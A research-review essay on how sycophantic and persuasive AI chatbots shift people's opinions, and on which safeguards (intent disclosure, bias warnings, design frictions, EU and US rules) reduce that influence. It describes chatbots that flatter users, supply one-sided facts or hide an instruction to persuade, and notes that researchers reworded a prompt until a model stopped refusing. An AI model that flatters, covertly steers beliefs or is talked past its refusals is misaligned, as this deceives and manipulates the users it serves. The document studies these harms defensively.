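These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from entrenchment. They had no group without AI. They also had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results would look the same if the endorsing chatbot had no effect and the disapproving one persuaded people that they were in the wrong.

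*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain in experiments covering four topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a chatbot with no special instructions, and others to one that validated or challenged their views, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The sycophantic chatbots also affected how people saw themselves, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

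Two details make these results less alarming. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that the explicitly sycophantic or challenging versions shifted them only some of the time. In the political experiments, the greater extremity and certainty were traced to one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If Ruth's chatbot entrenched her view of tests, the additional reasons it listed for disliking them would probably matter more than its compliments.

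### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison that the conflict experiments lacked. They recruited about 1,500 American adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. Participants shared money with a stranger, forecast share prices, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most tasks involved real money.

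Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk to a chatbot for about three minutes first. Some chatbots had only ordinary instructions, and others also had a line telling them to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. It was also fairly typical. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of them gave more supporting points than opposing ones.

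They measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. In the sharing task, for instance, this was the gap between people inclined to give a lot and those inclined to give little. The table shows averages across all the tasks, with choices measured in standard deviations.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
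| Share of the AI's points that supported the person's leaning | None given | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | Baseline | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | Baseline | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, because both groups moved towards the middle. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which was not a significant change. The extra sycophancy therefore left people further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but no further apart than people who had used no AI.

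Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would polarise choices. Only 2.4% predicted both that it would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against that effect.

Participants also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a borderline result. In the conflict experiments, people preferred the sycophantic AI, but the alternative was an AI that disapproved of them. People may like some validation without wanting more than ordinary chatbots already give.

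Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot made people's choices more alike because it was informative as well as agreeable. While 62% of its points supported a person's leaning, the person was more likely to have overlooked the other 38%. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after the ordinary chat. Extra time to think is unlikely to explain the effect, because people spent as long with the more sycophantic chatbot but their choices moved much less.

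The size of the narrowing is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who wavered could only switch sides, and random switching would look like moderation. When the researchers used people's certainty about their choices in those tasks instead of the choices themselves, the estimated narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

The researchers also compared three parts of sycophancy and found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted how much a conversation narrowed or widened the gap, followed by agreement and then flattery. This is a correlation, since nobody varied flattery on its own, but it fits the finding that one-sided facts made political attitudes more extreme.

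### Chatbots that argue and chatbots that agree

The economists' chatbot did not argue for a side, so their experiment provides little evidence about persuasion. The voice study that Frantzi and colleagues published in October 2026 provides more, because the AI took a position on feminism in two of its groups. On a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), the AI moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when it argued that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued the other, compared with the control group.

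Another model checked the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge. An AI that disagreed could still count as sycophantic if it softened its disagreement enough. The model found sycophancy in 87% of the conversations where the AI had a side and 98% of those where it had none.

Sycophancy had no detectable relationship with opinion change, although people in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the AI more persuasive. How persuasive people find a chatbot is evidently a poor guide to how much it has changed their minds.

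But this result can't rule out a sizeable effect of sycophancy. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it, so the estimate has a margin of error of about half a point either way, which is more than the whole shift towards "too far". The researchers also observed sycophancy rather than controlling it, and people who invite it may differ from people who don't. Praise would be even harder to study this way, because enthusiastic validation appeared in at least 94% of the conversations in every group.

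The quality of the argument did differ between the two positions. When the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it offered evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, those figures were 88% and 24.5%. The AI was more persuasive on the side where it more often gave evidence and addressed people's reasons, as the informational explanation predicts, although good arguments may also have been easier to find for that side.

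In November 2026, Naveed and Fain randomly varied how sycophantic the AI was. Besides the version that put accuracy first, they used an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Participants discussed social media content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

Opinions changed about equally often with every version, but that count includes changes in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish entrenchment from persuasion. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 26% to 28% with the other three. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one.

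The strongly sycophantic version did not entrench users' opinions more than the ordinary one did. In a separate test, the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time, so there may have been little room to increase agreement.

Naveed and Fain also tried the four versions as writing helpers. Another 198 people drafted two complaint emails and revised them after feedback. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words, compared with about seven for those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The final emails were equally good in all four groups. This shows that an agreeable helper can reduce how much people revise. However, the feedback came through a chat window, and the researchers did not measure anyone's opinions.

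The effects of sycophancy in autocomplete are therefore unknown. Autocomplete can agree with writers, though, as Jakesch and colleagues' model did with strongly opinionated ones until the researchers added a second instruction. Without such an instruction, a writing assistant might complete Ruth's arguments against tests and entrench her view, much as a chatbot would by giving her one-sided facts.

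### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study used as a comparison.

| Study | What the sycophantic AI was compared with | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | An AI that disapproved | Their own behaviour in a conflict |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Ordinary and challenging chatbots | Political topics |
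| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat, and a less sycophantic chatbot | Thirty decisions, mostly for money |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Conversations that happened not to be sycophantic | Feminism |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary and accuracy-first chatbots | Three policies |

If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the people who didn't chat, they would have found that the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. They could easily have concluded that sycophancy polarises people. Including the no-chat group showed that the extra sycophancy mostly cancelled the moderating effect of ordinary advice. The same could be true of the conflict experiments.

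Another possible reason is that people behave differently when making a choice than when reporting an attitude. Someone with money at stake has a reason to take inconvenient information seriously, while someone answering a survey has nothing to lose. But Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how confident they were that the right choice lay on the side they had leaned towards. That is closer to an attitude, and the ordinary chatbot did not polarise those answers either.

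The subject probably matters more, because it determines what an AI can add. On a tax question, a chatbot may have information the user lacks. In a quarrel between Ruth and her sister, it has only Ruth's account, and unless it asks how her sister saw things, its agreement adds only encouragement. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks involved small sums and strangers. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

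An agreeable AI can still mislead people on questions that have a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, and the feedback they received tended to confirm their guesses in some groups and contradict them in others. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. Someone who sees only examples that fit a wrong guess cannot find out that it is wrong. Ruth's question about tests has both factual and personal sides, so an agreeable chatbot could moderate her view or harden it, depending on whether it mentioned anything she had left out.

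### Whether praise helps a chatbot persuade

None of these experiments can show whether praise by itself moves people towards the AI's position. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) did separate praise from agreement. In that study, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral tone. Independently of its tone, the chatbot either adapted to their opinion or kept presenting both sides. All versions drew on the same information.

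Praise gave people a stronger sense of dealing with someone (4.10 points out of 7, compared with 3.56), and people who had this sense also trusted the chatbot more. But when the chatbot praised people, it seemed less authentic if it also adapted to their opinion (3.55) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). Without praise, it seemed more authentic if it adapted (4.09 compared with 3.71). Agreement may seem sincere on its own but look like an attempt to please when it comes with compliments.

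Praise might still make a chatbot more persuasive when it disagrees with the user. If the chatbot calls Ruth thoughtful and still argues for tests, she has less reason to suspect it of telling her what she wants to hear. But Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot argued for neither side, so people had no position to move towards. Greater trust is also not the same as a changed opinion, and neither is the liking that people showed for flattering computers in the 1990s.

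Average attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly, but some people on both sides may have become more entrenched, with their shifts cancelling out in the average. The praise may also have been too subtle, since people rated the praising chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 compared with 4.81).

One of the conflict experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* is a rough test of whether a warm tone makes an AI's criticism more convincing. Its 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour in question, in a tone that was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. With either kind of reply, tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

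This fits with Boissin and colleagues' finding that a human-like style did not make corrections of conspiracy beliefs more effective. However, warmth is different from praise, and these participants only imagined that the conflict was theirs. With only about 200 people in each group, the experiment could detect a difference of about d = 0.28 between warm and neutral criticism, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

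## Which safeguards reduce the influence

To work, a safeguard has to act on a cause of the shift in opinion. Making Ruth's chatbot less friendly or less flattering would probably do little to protect her opinions, since neither quality seems to change many minds. The table lists five possible causes and what people have tried against each.

| Possible cause | Typical safeguard | Where it fits | Have researchers measured opinions? |
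|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent | Saying what the AI has instructions to argue for | Both tools | In conversation |
| Biased content | Warning about a slant, or correcting the model | Both tools | In both, with different results |
| Human-like cues | A plainer style, or reminders that it is an AI | Mainly conversation | In conversation |
| Praise and agreement | Warnings about flattery, or a less agreeable model | Mainly conversation | In conversation |
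| Uncritical acceptance | Extra steps that make people think or write more | Both tools | Hardly at all |

### Hidden intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two kinds of disclosure. Identity disclosure means telling people they are dealing with an AI, while intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt, including the instruction not to mention its goal. All participants knew the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy".

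The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. The first group saw an ordinary chat window. Before chatting, the second group had to keep a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge open for at least ten seconds, and they then saw a banner throughout the chat. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, its orders to hide its goal, and the wording of its instructions. Their banner said that the chatbot was instructed to change their opinion.

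| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, but it gave them almost no new information. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

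In the researchers' main analysis, intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a margin of error of about 2.4. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the instructions said they argued back more in their heads, and they found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also did not leave early, averaging 3.4 messages compared with 3.0 in the group without a disclosure.

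The reduction might be smaller on other topics, because the researchers chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had been persuasive. The reduction was 6.2 points in the half of the 60 policies where those chatbots had been less persuasive and 7.6 points in the other half, but all 60 came from about the most persuadable third of the original pool.

The study also had no comparison group that skipped the chat, so it shows how many points the disclosure removed but not what share of the chatbot's influence that was. As a hypothetical example, if two points of each shift would have happened without any conversation, the disclosure would have reduced the chatbot's influence by about 60% rather than half.

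Some of the reduction may be in what people reported rather than in what they thought. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did. The researchers asked for opinions only right after the chat, so they could not check whether the difference lasted.

The disclosure also quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a deceptive campaign could show people harmless instructions and give the chatbot different ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and auditable.

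An experiment with static messages suggests that AI labels don't work better on text whose source is unclear. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Only 31% of the group without a label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label was new information to most of the people who saw it, and nearly all of them believed it.

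The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 points on average. The shift differed by only 0.1 points between messages labeled as AI-written and those with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Older people were somewhat less persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written, but otherwise the result held across parties, education levels and experience with AI. The label described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. Even so, learning that an AI wrote an argument doesn't seem to make it less convincing, which weakens the idea that identity labels fail only because people already know they are dealing with an AI.

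Even a quite general warning about intent can apparently work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a chat that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this kind of warning reduced opinion change by about 48%.

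The reduction looks smaller in points. It was 1.8 points in the experiment on housing policy, which used GPT-4.1. In the experiment on 15 contested issues, which used Grok 4.5, it was 3.2 points, a borderline result. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, and for them the reduction was 3.5 points, hardly more than with the general warning alone. But the 3.2 and 3.5 point estimates each had a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the extra detail.

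The percentage is also uncertain. The chatbots nearly always argued against the person's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. That tendency probably explains some of the movement in both groups. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair because they were assigned to the groups at random.

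Intent disclosure would also suit writing suggestions. Before Ruth starts writing, her assistant could show her its instructions to favour standardised tests. The autocomplete experiments included warnings about bias, but nobody appears to have shown writers a slanted assistant's actual instructions and then measured their opinions.

### Biased content

Warnings about an AI's slant reduced its influence somewhat in conversation but not with autocomplete, whether people saw them before or after writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the 2026 *Science Advances* paper, also reports the autocomplete result.

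The evidence from conversation comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. Some people first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which shrank the correction by 23%. Adding a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party shrank it by 28%. Both warnings had a larger effect than a neutral notice about biases that AI companies try to correct. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot rather than ignored it.

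A designer can also show people a tool's leanings without presenting them as a fault. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* did this with a chart of the AI's values. The researchers expected a chart that also showed the person's own values to work better, but it did not make people's essays more distinctive. Whether either chart keeps the tool from shifting people's opinions is unknown.

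The alternative to warning people is to correct the content. This has worked in conversation: GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate information. Accuracy is a weaker safeguard on a question like Ruth's, because a chatbot can make a one-sided case for tests using only true statements. A writing assistant could target the slant directly by offering half-sentences from both sides whenever she pauses, but the main autocomplete experiments did not test this.

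### Human-like cues

Safeguards against human-like cues mostly apply to chatbots, since writing suggestions have few such cues. Designers can make a chatbot's style plainer or have it remind people that it is an AI. *CompanionSim* (2026), which used simulated conversations to study human-like behaviour, found that a chatbot's statements about being an AI made it less likeable and reduced people's trust in its competence. Reduced trust might make a chatbot less persuasive, but these results concern people's impressions of the chatbot rather than changes in their opinions.

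Studies of persuasion give little reason to expect that a plainer style would do much to reduce a chatbot's influence. Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like manner made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs, and in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) the most persuasive assistant was the neutral one that did not adapt its arguments to the person. Adding only warmth, or only references to the person's situation, made the assistant less persuasive, but neither cue had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the replies. A rule requiring chatbots to sound neutral could therefore leave their influence on opinions unchanged, or even increase it slightly. The rule might still limit people's attachment to chatbots, which is a separate reason to want one.

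### Praise and agreement

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners for the whole conversation:

- a statement that the chatbot is an AI
- a warning that it may agree with people even when they are wrong
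- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as slightly less objective and feel slightly less inclined to use it again (d = 0.11 to 0.18). But the warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The estimated reductions in feeling in the right were d = 0.08 and 0.09, and the true effect could be as large as 0.2, so the warnings may have helped a little, but not enough for this fairly large study to detect.

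Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings did not address the source of the influence, because people felt just as understood and validated as before. They add that people often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. They worry that warnings could give people a false sense of protection and would rather change the model, for example by having it ask questions or raise the other person's point of view.

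Changing the model is probably the better approach for opinions too. One-sided facts seem to entrench people more than compliments do, so a model that mentions what Ruth has overlooked should help more than one that just stops calling her thoughtful. The same is probably true of autocomplete.

### Why some warnings worked and others failed

The warnings that failed were not simply vaguer or harder to notice than the ones that worked.

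| Study | What people learned | When | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, method and instructions | Before and during the chat | About half as large a shift |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can have instructions to persuade | Before the chat | About half as large a shift |
| *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* | The model leans towards the opposing party | Before the chat | 23% to 28% less change |
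| The autocomplete experiment | The assistant is biased | Before or after writing | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes some books, and which ones | Before and during shopping | No significant reduction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with people who are wrong | During the chat | No reliable reduction |

Several explanations are possible, but they are hypotheses, because these studies also differ in topic, model and outcome.

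Warnings may work better when they are specific. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly what the chatbot would argue and how. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers which books the chatbot was promoting, but not that it would describe the other books flatly and with caveats. When shoppers later learned how the experiment had worked, those who had seen the labels were put off their book as often as those who hadn't, so the labels had evidently left out something that mattered. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one, which suggests that people don't need the details to resist.

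The timing of a warning explains even less about whether it works. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked although people saw it only before the chat, while the sycophancy banner and the "Sponsored" labels stayed in view and had little effect. A reminder beside each autocomplete suggestion might still help, because a writer can easily forget a warning from ten minutes earlier.

Sponsorship labels may have had a weak effect because most shoppers already expect shops to promote things. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious. But this cannot explain the autocomplete result, because most writers had not noticed the slant, so the warning should have surprised them.

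A more promising explanation is that a warning works when people can use it to argue back. In a political chat, Ruth sees a claim, remembers that the chatbot favors one side and looks for a flaw. When she is writing, she sees half a sentence that is true, even if it leaves things out, and the warning gives her no reason to reject it. When she asks about a quarrel with her sister, the chatbot tells her she is right, and she may not want to argue with it. Two of the studies found an increase in counterarguing, which fits this explanation, but neither can show that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in opinion.

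The surveys may also have contributed. The autocomplete researchers disguised the purpose of their survey, but people who had read about a chatbot's instructions to persuade could easily guess what theirs was for. Some of them may have under-reported how much their opinions changed.

### Uncritical acceptance

A design friction is a deliberate obstacle that slows people down so that they think more or do more of the work. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six of them in a writing chatbot. Twenty-four people each wrote eight short paragraphs, one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They rated their ownership of each paragraph from 1 to 5.

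| Friction | Rise in ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot (2.00) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 |
| A reply disappears after 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| People draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | 1.04 |
| People hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

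Ownership was highest, at 4.71, when people wrote without AI. The questioning chatbot also helped people remember what they had written, raising their recall score from 0.38 to about 0.78 out of 1. But every friction made the task more demanding, and each took longer on average than writing without AI. Some people found ways around the frictions, including one who padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the minimum length.

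Chen and Gero did not measure opinions, so we can't assume that more ownership means less influence. If the behavioural explanation is right, a chatbot that asks Ruth only about the benefits of tests might shift her opinion more than a paragraph she pastes in, because she would write the case for tests herself. The friction most likely to protect her is having to write down her own view first, although it was among the least effective at raising ownership.

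The nearest evidence on opinions comes from a test of shorter replies. In one version of the conversations in *Just the facts*, the researchers told the model to be as brief as it could while still persuading people. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims by about a third. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. The difference was not significant, but there was no evidence that a length limit would make a chatbot less persuasive. A one-sentence limit would be much stricter, and nobody has tested its effect on opinions.

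For writing suggestions, Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose tools that produce nothing unless the writer keeps making choices. They describe the amount of work a tool does with a ratio:

amplification ratio = information in the tool's output ÷ information in the user's input

Information here means entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is. A chatbot that turns a one-line request into an essay has a high ratio of output information to input information. One of Arnold and Kim's designs lowers this ratio by having the writer build the AI's reply a word or short phrase at a time, either choosing from a few alternatives or typing something else. In their example, a writer who sees "revolutionized", "presents" and "is" side by side notices that the first is an exaggeration. Another design highlights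 places where the writer might change the text and hints at a possible edit, but leaves the writing to them.

Seeing alternatives might make a slant easier to spot if they don't all lean the same way. Arnold and Kim tried the designs only informally, and they warn that people could still accept suggestions without thinking and that the tool could influence their opinions. The 30% of writers in the first standardised testing experiment who shifted without accepting any text are a reason to take that warning seriously.

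A tool can also show people how much they have borrowed. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), an indicator showed people how closely their text resembled the AI's suggestion as they wrote, and they used it to decide when to rephrase. Such an indicator would suit both conversational AI and writing suggestions, but its effect on opinions is unknown. Rephrasing a slanted sentence makes the text less similar to the suggestion but leaves the slant in the argument.

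### Laws and company rules

The EU rule that covers most chatbots requires the kind of disclosure that has reduced influence least in experiments. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. In *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, the European Commission (2026) says that the Act's transparency obligations will help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation.

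The first part of that claim is reasonable, at least where people would otherwise be unsure. The evidence doesn't support the second part for opinions, since an AI label did not reduce the influence of a persuasive chatbot, static messages or a sycophantic adviser. The rule may still be worthwhile, because people may have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their minds.

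The rule applies less clearly to writing suggestions. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists four conditions for an interactive system, including that its provider intends it to interact with people. Ruth's autocomplete may not meet that condition, because she uses it to write and doesn't converse with it. Even if the rule applies, it would only require telling her that the grey text comes from an AI, which she already knows, and not that someone has instructed the AI to favour tests.

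The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer to what worked. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, and to explain the main reasons for showing them to a particular person if the sponsor used personal data to target them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model, though it does not govern AI chatbots. Copying it might not be enough, because all their participants knew that a campaign for the policy was behind the chatbot, and those given no further details still shifted by more than 12 points. The instructions, or the plain statement that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion, must have reduced the shift among participants who saw both. The experiment tested these together, so it cannot show which one a law should require.

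Laws on companion chatbots mostly address harms other than opinion change. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to tell people that a companion chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably take it for a human. It also includes measures on self-harm and the protection of minors, which the studies of opinion change do not evaluate. A New York bill, S9051B, would ban features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues, who cite both, tested the plain AI notice in a chat about personal conflicts and found no detectable effect. Restrictions on features go further than notices because they change the product, and they might reduce attachment, but the experiments on persona give little reason to expect a large effect on political opinions.

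AI companies have also published rules for their own models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to be sycophantic and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to avoid flattery and to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. These rules apply to the model's behaviour, which is the right target if warnings about sycophancy have so little effect.

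However, a model that doesn't favor a product or policy by default can still promote one when instructed to. The models in Salvi and colleagues' experiment promoted the sponsored books, and GPT-5.6 Terra argued for the policies that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned to it. In early tests, it refused five out of ten times when asked to support a flat tax rate "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After the researchers softened the wording to say that some of these people might pay more tax, it complied all ten times.

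A rule that allows persuasion through evidence also allows the method that worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots. To limit this kind of influence, a company would have to require balance or bar customers from using its models for covert campaigns, as well as forbidding emotional pressure and flattery.

### What safeguards cost

Anything that makes people more resistant to a chatbot can also make them resist it when it is right. The clearest example is the warning about partisan bias, because that chatbot was correcting misconceptions. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots. A politician could use similar claims of bias to keep supporters from accepting inconvenient corrections.

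Disclosing an intent to persuade may weaken persuasion less when the belief is plainly false. In one version of the conversations in *Just the facts*, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary version. The difference was not significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to more than half of the effect.

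Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on the mix of accurate and misleading conversations people have. Suppose Ruth has ten conversations with chatbots, eight accurate and two misleading. Each accurate one moves her 10 points towards the truth, and each misleading one moves her 10 points away (all figures are invented). If the effects add up, she ends 80 − 20 = 60 points closer to the truth. A warning that halves every effect leaves her 40 − 10 = 30 points closer, which is worse than no warning. A safeguard that halves only the misleading effects leaves her 80 − 10 = 70 points closer.

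Orchinik and Rand are somewhat reassured that their warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. But they tested it only on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say researchers still need to study how it affects helpful persuasion. Intent disclosure is more selective than a general warning because it applies only to chatbots instructed to persuade, but it doesn't distinguish a health service that encourages vaccination from a company that hides a product's risks.

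Disclosure may also harm honest organisations more than dishonest ones. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A public body that admits to using a persuasive chatbot risks this reaction, while a campaign that hides its purpose avoids it unless somebody checks.

Limits on content can be more selective. Requiring accuracy mainly weakens the case for false conclusions. Telling a model to avoid facts would be a poor safeguard, because in *Just the facts* conspiracy beliefs fell by only 3.8 points with that instruction, compared with 10.9 without it. On questions like Ruth's, where accurate facts support both sides, the equivalent of an accuracy requirement would be a tool that also offers the strongest points against the position it favours.
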